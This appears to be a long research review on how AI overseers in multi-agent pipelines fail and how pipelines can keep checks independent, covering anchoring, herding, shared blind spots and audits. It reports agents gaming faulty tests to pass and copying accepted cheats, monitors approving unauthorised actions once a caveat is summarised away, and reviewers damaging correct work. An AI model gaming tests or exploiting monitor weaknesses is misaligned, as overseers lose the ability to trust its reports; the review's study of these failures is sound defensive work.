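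We can learn little about honest mistakes from these rates, because the supervised models were trying to win. Engels and colleagues also tested single rungs and multiplied the results instead of building a full ladder. They acknowledge that dependence between real rungs could reduce errors or make them worse. If the four rungs in the table always succeeded or failed together, the ladder would work 76% of the time instead of 33%. It would work less than 33% of the time if a model that had passed with a small flaw then supervised the next one badly. The calculation also includes no correction rate, so one failed rung makes the whole ladder fail, just as one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong in LeCun's formula.

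### When a critique is easier to judge than the work

A critique can save the next overseer effort by showing where to look. If the reviewer of the thermostat briefing had written "the paper gives 14% only for the worst-insulated houses", the second overseer could have confirmed that in a minute. But when a reviewer misses an error, the next overseer gets a general approval such as "Figures consistent and sourced", and testing that means doing the whole review again.

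Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested repeated critique with 32 people and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered the questions. Critics saw two of these answers and gave their own, and second-order critics also saw two critiques. In mathematics, average accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% for a third round of criticism. On an English reading test, the four figures were 49%, 58%, 61% and 67%. Later stages usually took no longer than the first, and participants felt more confident in them.

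Each later stage also draws on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared each one with votes that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, a vote among answers scored 82% and a vote among critiques scored 87%. Across the five subjects, critiques of critiques beat a vote among critiques by 0 to 4 percentage points. With only 64 questions per subject, differences that small could be due to chance. The evidence that critics improve on first answers is much stronger than the evidence that a second layer of critics improves on the first layer.

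People could also improve on a model that outperformed them. On harder mathematics questions, participants alone scored 44% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. Participants who judged the model's answers scored 69%, and those who judged its critiques scored 70%. But judging a further level of AI critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

AI critics did much worse when they had to replace people entirely. Wen and colleagues sorted the critics' results by whether the two answers they received were right:

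| Answers the critic received | Gemma 2 9B critic right | Qwen2.5 14B critic right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When one answer is right and the other wrong, choosing at random would score 50%. When both answers were wrong, second-order critics recovered the right one only 4.8% of the time with Gemma and 1.6% with Qwen. So in these models, the extra layer mostly endorsed the answers it was given. Both are small models from 2024, and Wen and colleagues argue that training models specifically to criticise would help.

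### What the upper layers can see

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that if each judge sees only what the layer below passes on, no later judge can have more information than the first. A later judge might still make better use of the same information, and the proof doesn't apply if that judge can open the original source.

However, access to the original may not be enough for an AI overseer to correct errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an AI editor received two AI reviews of each research paper together with the full manuscript. Its decisions matched those of the publication venue 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average review score of at least 6 also matched them 60.6% of the time. Reading the manuscript therefore brought no measurable gain over the rule, though agreement with the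 venue is a rough standard because venues make mistakes too.

Information can also be lost before it reaches an overseer. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave AI monitors 40 proposed actions that would be acceptable only with proper authorization. A note said that another agent claimed to have authorization, and marked the claim as unverified. With the mark in place, three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the actions. After a summariser and a memory tool had shortened the note in the ordinary way, it looked like permission rather than an unchecked claim, and the same monitors approved 57% to 81%.

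The monitors weren't especially good at telling risky requests from harmless ones beforehand. With the mark in place, they also rejected 47% to 100% of harmless requests. When Hu used a better summariser, the wording about verification survived 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Preserving a caveat therefore helps only if the next overseer gives it proper weight.

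### Reviewers who know the earlier verdict

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) compared blind AI judges with AI judges that were shown an earlier verdict in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Their clearest test used 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted each message into one of three classes, and an older AI model had misclassified 222 of them.

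GPT-4.1 reclassified those 222 messages. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the earlier label, and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 an invented wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the older model had got right. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one, and 17 of the 167 answers it had got right without a label changed to the wrong label it was shown.

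Hiding the label nearly doubled the number of corrections, from 25 to 48, but the blind reviewer still left 174 of the 222 errors in place. It also misclassified 52 messages that the older model had got right, so replacing every old label with the blind reviewer's would have slightly increased the total number of errors.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without seeing an earlier score that was in fact random. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest in code review. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so this part of the study shows how models react to a failing score but not to a passing one.

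An experiment on content moderation comes closer to testing approvals. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) asked six open models whether content was harmful. The models judged each item alone, then again after seeing that six invented peers had either abstained or given the wrong verdict, which for a harmful item meant approving it.

| Error | Peers abstain | Peers give the wrong verdict |
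|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer misses a harmful item | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Majority of six misses a harmful item | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Average reviewer flags a harmless item | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Majority of six flags a harmless item | 43% | 100% |

False approvals made the average reviewer miss far more unsafe items, but they barely affected the majority vote because only one of the six models readily followed them. False alarms swayed reviewers more often. Reviewers switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time when peers pushed them that way, compared with 17% for "safe". When most reviewers are wrong about an item, a majority vote does worse than a single reviewer, as in Condorcet's jury theorem when jurors are more often wrong than right. Models trained to be cautious about harm may not show the same asymmetry when they check facts or sums.

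Seeing what others concluded can also help. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. An automated measure of how far their answers endorsed falsehoods was 0.14 with no peers, and it fell to 0.09 when all the peers were right. It rose to 0.33 when all the peers were wrong, and to 0.40 when wrong peers were labeled as authorities, the most harmful condition. These models were answering questions, not reviewing work. If reviewers respond in the same way, seeing a reliable colleague's verdict may well improve their decisions, but those decisions are no longer an independent check on the colleague.

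*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that reviewing in a new session, which should remove the cue that the model did the work, had only a small and statistically insignificant advantage over reviewing in the original conversation.

Song's main experiment used 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the share may have risen because the outside model was the better reviewer. Shared blind spots would need a separate test. In an earlier pilot, which Song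 treats with caution, later reviewers who could see the previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

### Overseers that damage good work

An overseer that can change work can introduce errors as well as correct them. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) let two open models replace another agent's choice among seven policies. The choice had to do as much good as possible without breaking one firm limit. When the agent had already chosen the best policy, each model replaced it with a worse one in 85 of 96 cases.

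The reviewers' form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged changes. Ali therefore added options to keep the choice or refer it elsewhere for a decision. Qwen3-8B then kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral Small replaced all 48.

Ali also tested a rule that let a reviewer overrule a choice only by showing, in a form a program could check, that the choice broke the firm limit and the replacement did not. The rule protected every correct choice and, on the policy tasks, reviewers repaired as many violations as before. But it blocked changes to choices that were permitted but not the best. On a second set of tasks, about public projects, this lowered the share of such cases that ended with the best choice by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how often the first agent is already right.

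A false alarm can also lead the original agent to damage its own work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 14 models finished a task correctly or took over correct work, then received a message that wrongly blamed the work for a later problem. The agents had evidence supporting the work but could not get the facts needed to settle the question, so they should have left it alone and asked for more information. The worst-performing model damaged the work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding the evidence that supported it.

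AI overseers do better in *ReplayRCA* (2026), where they watch agents at work and can interrupt them. After a deduction for interruptions, the best overseer prevented 29.1 points of damage, and a small open model prevented 27.5. Together, the overseers raised false alarms in 21 of 149 reviews (14%) of runs that were going to succeed. These overseers could see the agent's actions, whereas an overseer that reviews verdicts may see only a conclusion.

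### A verdict is also a message

A verdict decides what happens to one piece of work, but in many pipelines later agents also read the verdict. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the consequences in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The rest ran on other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and four more from OpenAI.

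Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions were to report such faults and not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of one another's submissions, each normally marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

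Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what was recorded about it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, although accepted cheats spread more. Without any labels, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with them.

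In another experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the labels after reading the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual standard for overseers. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Exposure cannot explain all of that 34%, because the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents who cheated without seeing a cheat ranged from 0% to 44% across the experiments, depending partly on the instructions. A single sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

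Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. One is that later agents learn from an acceptance what the system tolerates, which a rejection or an audit can partly undo. The other is that they see a working solution in the record, and rejecting it doesn't change that while it stays visible. Whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the copying is still untested.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. Placement also mattered, as a note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, had almost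 no effect.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after the first agents responded to a planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. When the same conversation continued with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

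Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so this kind of herding isn't inevitable. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

These agents deliberately broke a rule they had read, and copying helped them pass. Copying a false figure marked "rejected" brings no such benefit, so the figure may spread less. Still, if a pipeline stores a rejected claim next to its verdict, every later agent can read the claim again. Retracted scientific papers pose a similar problem because other authors continue to cite them.

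### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that these checks range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation. In an independent check, the second nurse might work out the dose from the prescription. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and ask, "Five millilitres, yes?", but the chart ends up with the same two signatures as it would after an independent check.

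This makes it hard to tell whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer medication errors than one. Most studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it.

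Many double-checks are also incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants performed a median of 1 of the 7 steps in a double-check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most common step. On real wards, interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse make proper checks harder. AI reviewers face fewer of these pressures, but an "approved" in a log, like a second signature, is little evidence of what the reviewer checked.

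### A measurement that would settle the question

The most useful number is the share of a first reviewer's missed errors that a second reviewer catches. To measure it, researchers could collect mistakes that agents made in ordinary work and that a first AI reviewer approved, along with correct work it also approved. Each second reviewer would then receive the work alone, the work with the first reviewer's approval, the work with the approval and its reasons, or the approval alone. The second reviewers should be current models, and some should know the first reviewer's track record. In half the cases, the second reviewer should be able to open the original sources.

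If the second reviewer catches 20% of missed errors when blind, researchers would need about 900 missed errors in each condition to show that an approval reduces this to 15%. They would also have to count how much correct work the second reviewer spoils. If 5% of approved work is wrong and the reviewer corrects 20% of that wrong work, it fixes 1% of all approved work. The extra layer would then spoil more work than it fixes if it spoiled more than about 1.05% of the correct work.

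In a second stage, researchers could pass the verdicts to new agents, with the rejected work either visible or removed, and record how often those agents repeat the original mistake. To test ladders, they would need to run at least two rungs in a row and check whether the second fails more often when the first has let an error through.

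## Which pipeline designs keep checks independent?

The designer of a pipeline may not be able to make an overseer more accurate, but can decide what it sees and when. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that 200 of 1,000 pieces of work are wrong, that each of three overseers working alone misses 30% of the wrong pieces, and that a single rejection stops a piece. "Sealed" means that each overseer decides before seeing any other verdict.

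| Arrangement | Wrong pieces released | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 6% |
| Three sealed overseers with unrelated misses | 200 × 0.3³ = 5.4 | 0.5% |
| Three in turn, where a visible approval raises later misses to 80% | 200 × 0.3 × 0.8² = 38.4 | 3.8% |
| Three sealed overseers with a shared blind spot | 40 + 160 × 0.125³ = 40.3 | 4.0% |
| Two of these, plus one that uses a source or test outside the blind spot | (40 + 160 × 0.125²) × 0.3 = 12.8 | 1.3% |

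The shared blind spot covers 20% of the wrong work, so 40 pieces get past every overseer that has it. Each overseer also misses 20 of the other 160 wrong pieces (12.5%), for a total of 60. Adding a fourth or a tenth overseer of the same kind would hardly help, because those 40 pieces would still get through. Two overseers, one of them with the outside source, would release only 18 wrong pieces (200 × 0.3 × 0.3).

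More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good work, three overseers whose errors are independent send back 1 − 0.95³, or 14% of it. That is 114 of the 800 good pieces, compared with 40 for one overseer. Requiring two rejections instead of one before work is sent back would reduce the 114 to about 6, but it would let 43 wrong pieces through.

### Sealing the first judgement

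The most direct test of sealed judgements comes from *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of agents investigated their own failures. Each agent voted privately on which part of the system had caused the failure, but the researchers varied what it saw before voting. In one version, each agent wrote its own report on the session and then voted. In another, it also read everyone else's reports first. In a third, the agents could question one another as well.

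The researchers tested three models on three sets of failures. Reading the other reports made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations, from 0–39% of cases to 30–79%. On two of the sets, accuracy hardly changed. On the third, which used a trading system of 12 agents, it fell sharply:

| Model | Own report only | All reports | All reports and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% | 67% |
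| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% | 50% |

The trading sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that gave company results from the future, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. Agents that voted without reading the others' reports usually ignored the feed and named the real culprit. After reading the reports, many named both the culprit and the analyst who used the feed. The two then tied, and the team blamed the wrong agent.

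A team can also fail to benefit when its members improve. With GPT-OSS 120B, reading the reports raised the share of exactly correct votes on one set from 20% to 36%. The team's verdicts got no better, because members voted unanimously three times as often, which left fewer separate opinions to combine.

The sealed version beat a single AI judge in all nine combinations, but it used 5 to 23 times as many tokens. Most of those tokens go to having many agents read the same material, since keeping their reports separate uses no extra tokens. Letting the agents question one another raised token use to as much as 111 times that of the single judge.

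Appointing a devil's advocate takes fewer resources but seems to do little. Hussain and Nielbo found that on general knowledge questions, the share of right answers that models abandoned fell by 7.5 percentage points when one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer. A devil's advocate that proposed a second wrong answer made no clear difference. A dissenter is useful if it has a way to find the right answer.

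Sealing also does nothing about blind spots that the overseers already share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

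Nine judges therefore count as about 2.2 independent votes. If r stayed the same, even a thousand judges would count as no more than 1/r, or 2.6. Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using different families did not by itself make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

### Blind starters and agents that reveal their evidence

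Sealing every judgement prevents later agents from learning from earlier ones, so economists have studied sealing only some. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the effect of making a group of agents choose early, before they can see anyone else's choice. The remaining agents can then learn from the choices of these "guinea pigs", which no cascade has distorted.

Having the first agents choose blind, without seeing earlier choices, can greatly reduce errors in the cascade model, where each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In a row of 100 agents that all see the earlier choices, about 16 choose wrongly on average. If the first 16 choose blind, the average falls below 8, with about 5 of those errors coming from the blind agents. In a row of 1,000, the best number of blind agents is about 40, which reduces the average number of errors from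 156 to 15. The ideal blind group therefore grows much more slowly than the row.

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) spreads the blind choices along the whole row instead. Each agent has a known chance of ignoring everyone else and following its own signal. Later agents do not know which agents did this, but they can count the dissenters. If signals are 70% accurate, 70% of the agents following their own signals will dissent from a wrong cascade, compared with only 30% from a correct one. After enough of these agents have chosen, the others can tell whether the cascade is correct.

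The agents that reveal their own signals are wrong 30% of the time, so their share must shrink for the error rate to approach zero. But if it shrinks too quickly, they eventually stop appearing, and a wrong cascade can last forever. Peres and colleagues proved that the best compromise is for agent number t to reveal its signal with probability c/t, for a constant c. The error rate then falls in proportion to 1/t.

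When each agent's signal is right 70% of the time, the formula makes c about 24. The first 24 agents always reveal their signals, agent 100 reveals its signal with probability 24%, and agent 1,000 with probability 2.4%. The formula is exact only for extremely long rows, but it puts agent 1,000's error rate at roughly 0.7%, compared with 15.5% in an ordinary cascade.

A pipeline could copy this by occasionally sending a reviewer the work without the earlier verdicts. It could also record which reviews were blind, so that later agents wouldn't have to guess. However, a blind reviewer gives up whatever it could have learned from good earlier reviews. Both schemes also assume that each agent has its own evidence. Forty blind copies of one model that all misread the same sentence would supply far less evidence than the calculation assumes. The writer in the thermostat pipeline had no evidence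 to reveal.

### Passing on evidence and counting each source once

In the cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the simplest remedy for cascades is to share signals as well as choices. Real messages are often much less informative than those signals, and even a vote count can be better than a verdict.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) considers nine workers in three groups, whose leaders report to a coordinator. Two groups might vote 2–1 to accept a claim while the third votes 3–0 to reject it. If the leaders pass on only their group's verdict, the coordinator receives two acceptances and one rejection, although five of the nine workers voted to reject. Such reversals occur in 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns. If the workers err independently 20% of the time, passing on the vote counts instead lowers the coordinator's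 error rate from 3.0% to 2.0% and adds one bit to each message.

Another approach is to compare the evidence at the point where agents disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree that branches wherever they diverge. At each branching point, an auditor receives the steps the agents share and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the best-supported branch. A lone agent with a good argument can therefore beat a majority. But if every agent makes the same mistake, the tree doesn't branch there, so the auditor has nothing to compare.

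Sharing evidence too early can still cause herding. In the trading experiment, the agents' reports contained evidence from the session as well as lists of suspects, and accuracy collapsed when everyone read them. The experiment doesn't show which part of the reports caused this. A cautious designer could collect verdicts privately before sharing the evidence, and keep those verdicts in case discussion reduces accuracy.

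Pipelines also need to count sources instead of repetitions, which were easy to confuse in the citations Greenberg studied. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar problem among agents that all read the same feed. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation, and when they decided by majority vote, they accepted rumours more than half the time.

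That paper recommends recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. In the thermostat example, the record would show that the briefing, the housing plan and the press release all rely on one measurement. The hard part is keeping the record intact each time an agent summarises something. Even a perfect record of what the agents read can make two documents look independent when both copied their figure from a third that no agent opened.

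### Reopening the source and running outside tests

Opening the paper would have exposed the thermostat error within minutes. But reading every source takes a lot of work, so some systems do it only where a panel's agreement is least trustworthy. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where AI judges are likely to miss the same factual error, and checks those approvals against evidence.

An overseer who opens the source can still miss an error. In the experiment with the shared feed, a judge who could read the original material also accepted the rumours more than half the time. The agents had drawn a false connection between pieces of truthful evidence, so checking each piece separately would have revealed nothing wrong. An overseer also has to check whether the evidence supports the inference.

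Outside tests, such as running a program, redoing a calculation or checking a proof in Lean, depend even less on another model's judgement. Hussain and Nielbo recommend having agents work out whatever they can before they see their peers' answers. That order is still untested, because the models in their experiment saw the peers' answers before they started reasoning.

Somebody has to build such tests, and many claims in a briefing or a credit memo have no test. A bad test can also do harm. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated to pass a faulty test, and a Lean proof can be valid even if its formal statement leaves out part of the theorem.

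### A record of which claims the team has verified

*From Spark to Fire* tested a more elaborate defence, a program that reads every message between agents before delivering it. The program splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims:

- If the record supports a claim, the program marks it green and lets it through.
- If the record contradicts a claim, the program marks it red, blocks the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence.
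- If the record does neither, the program marks the claim yellow. Depending on the setting, it either passes the claim on with a warning or first tries to verify it.

An agent gets a limited number of chances to rewrite a message. After that, the program removes the red claims and delivers the rest, with warnings on any claims that are still yellow. Yellow claims never enter the confirmed record, so later agents can't cite them as established.

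The researchers planted a false claim in teams built with three frameworks: a chain, a mesh and a star. Some versions disguised the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives averages over all the teams and disguises:

| Defence | Claim kept out of the final output | Usable output without the claim | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
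| Tracking, yellow claims passed on with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracking, yellow claims from coordinators and similar agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Tracking, all yellow claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| A guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

*From Spark to Fire* reports that this prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the lightest setting, and some individual results were much worse. In the star-shaped team, for example, that setting kept the claim out only 58% of the time when it was disguised as company policy.

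Verifying the coordinator's yellow claims raised this to 86%, about as good as verifying everyone's. One would expect extra checks to matter most here, since a false claim that started with a coordinator had reached the whole team in the same study. The extra checks made little difference in the chain and the mesh. They made no difference in the star when the claim was disguised as a security fix, which all three settings blocked 77% of the time. In the star, checking the coordinator more than doubled the tokens used per usable output.

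The program had to be able to block messages to be effective. Without that power, it still examined every claim and used about 35,000 tokens per run, but kept the false claim out only 3% of the time, compared with 2% with no defence. This fits Hu's finding that monitors approved risky actions even when the warning was still visible to them. Checking whole messages without splitting them into claims kept the false claim out 40% of the time, but results varied widely.

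The program probably did so well because the researchers gave its verification step a reliable knowledge base that they had built themselves. A team working on a new question may have no such reference, and then most claims would stay yellow. The record can also entrench an error. If the program wrongly confirms a claim, it will mark every later restatement green, and the repetition will give the claim false authority.

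### Auditing verdicts that everyone agrees on

To save money, a designer might check only the cases where the overseers disagree. This works well if their errors are unrelated, but overseers that share a blind spot may agree on their worst mistakes, which would then go unchecked.

Krishnamaneni calculated when this becomes a problem, using simulated votes instead of real agents. Nine workers vote, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the verdicts. The table gives the share of final verdicts that are wrong:

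| Which verdicts the verifier checks | Bad evidence misleads each worker 80% of the time | Bad evidence misleads each worker 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Those with the closest votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| A random selection | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Those where a check is expected to help most | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When bad evidence misleads each worker 90% of the time, all nine are wrong 39% of the time (0.9⁹). In ordinary cases, where each worker is right 80% of the time, all nine are right only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). As a result, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, about twice the rate for verdicts in general. Checking only close votes misses these unanimous errors, but random checks find some of them.

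The best policy in the table requires the designer to know how often each kind of verdict is wrong. Full audits of randomly chosen work can show this, because they include cases that nobody thought suspicious. In the illustrative pipeline with a shared blind spot, the three sealed overseers release 726 pieces of work, of which 40 are wrong. An accurate audit of 50 randomly chosen pieces would find at least one error about 94% of the time. Small audits provide little information about rare mistakes, however. If only one piece in a thousand were wrong, the same audit would find an error about 5% of the time.

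An auditor who relies on the same bad evidence as the workers doesn't help. Krishnamaneni also considered a verifier that is always wrong when the workers' shared evidence is bad. When bad evidence misled each worker 80% of the time, having this verifier check everything raised the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8%. An audit therefore has to start from the original sources or an outside test, and the auditor should not see the workers' verdicts before checking.

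### When isolation is the wrong choice

Sealing judgements protects overseers from one another's mistakes, but workers often need to share information to do their jobs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the messages in 824 logs from agent teams. Of the errors they classified, 29% were missing details, and 27% were mismatched references, as when two agents use the same name for different things. Another 37% were corrupted facts or results, and 7% arose because an agent lacked the right skills. Isolating the agents could stop a corrupted result from spreading, but it would make missing details and mismatched names harder to fix.

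Their remedy, AgentAsk, adds a small model that reads each message as it passes from one agent to the next and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to phrase it. The model was trained first on examples from a stronger model, then with rewards for correct final answers and for questions that needed no follow-up, and a penalty for asking too often. In the thermostat pipeline, it might have asked the summariser whether the 14% applied to all houses, and the summariser, which still had the passage, would have gone back to it.

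AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four existing team frameworks. GPT-5 in the same role added 4.4 to 4.7 points. On school mathematics problems, AgentAsk increased one framework's costs by 5% and its running time by 8%, compared with 34% and 29% for GPT-5. AgentAsk stopped after one question for 83% of missing details but only about half of skill mismatches, and the answers could still have been wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove errors caused by the models' own flaws. An author who firmly believes a false figure will probably confirm it when asked, so a clarifying question does not replace an independent check.

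Isolation does the most harm when each step depends on what other agents have just done. In Kim and colleagues' Minecraft planning tasks, isolated workers did 70% worse than a single agent. Strict filters can do similar harm. In *From Spark to Fire*, the guard that checked whole messages usually kept the false claim out, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable result.

Designers can therefore let the workers communicate freely and hide only the overseers' first verdicts from one another. Three agents writing parts of one program need to agree on file formats and names. An overseer judging whether the parts fit together needs to see all of them, but it doesn't need to know that another overseer has already approved them.
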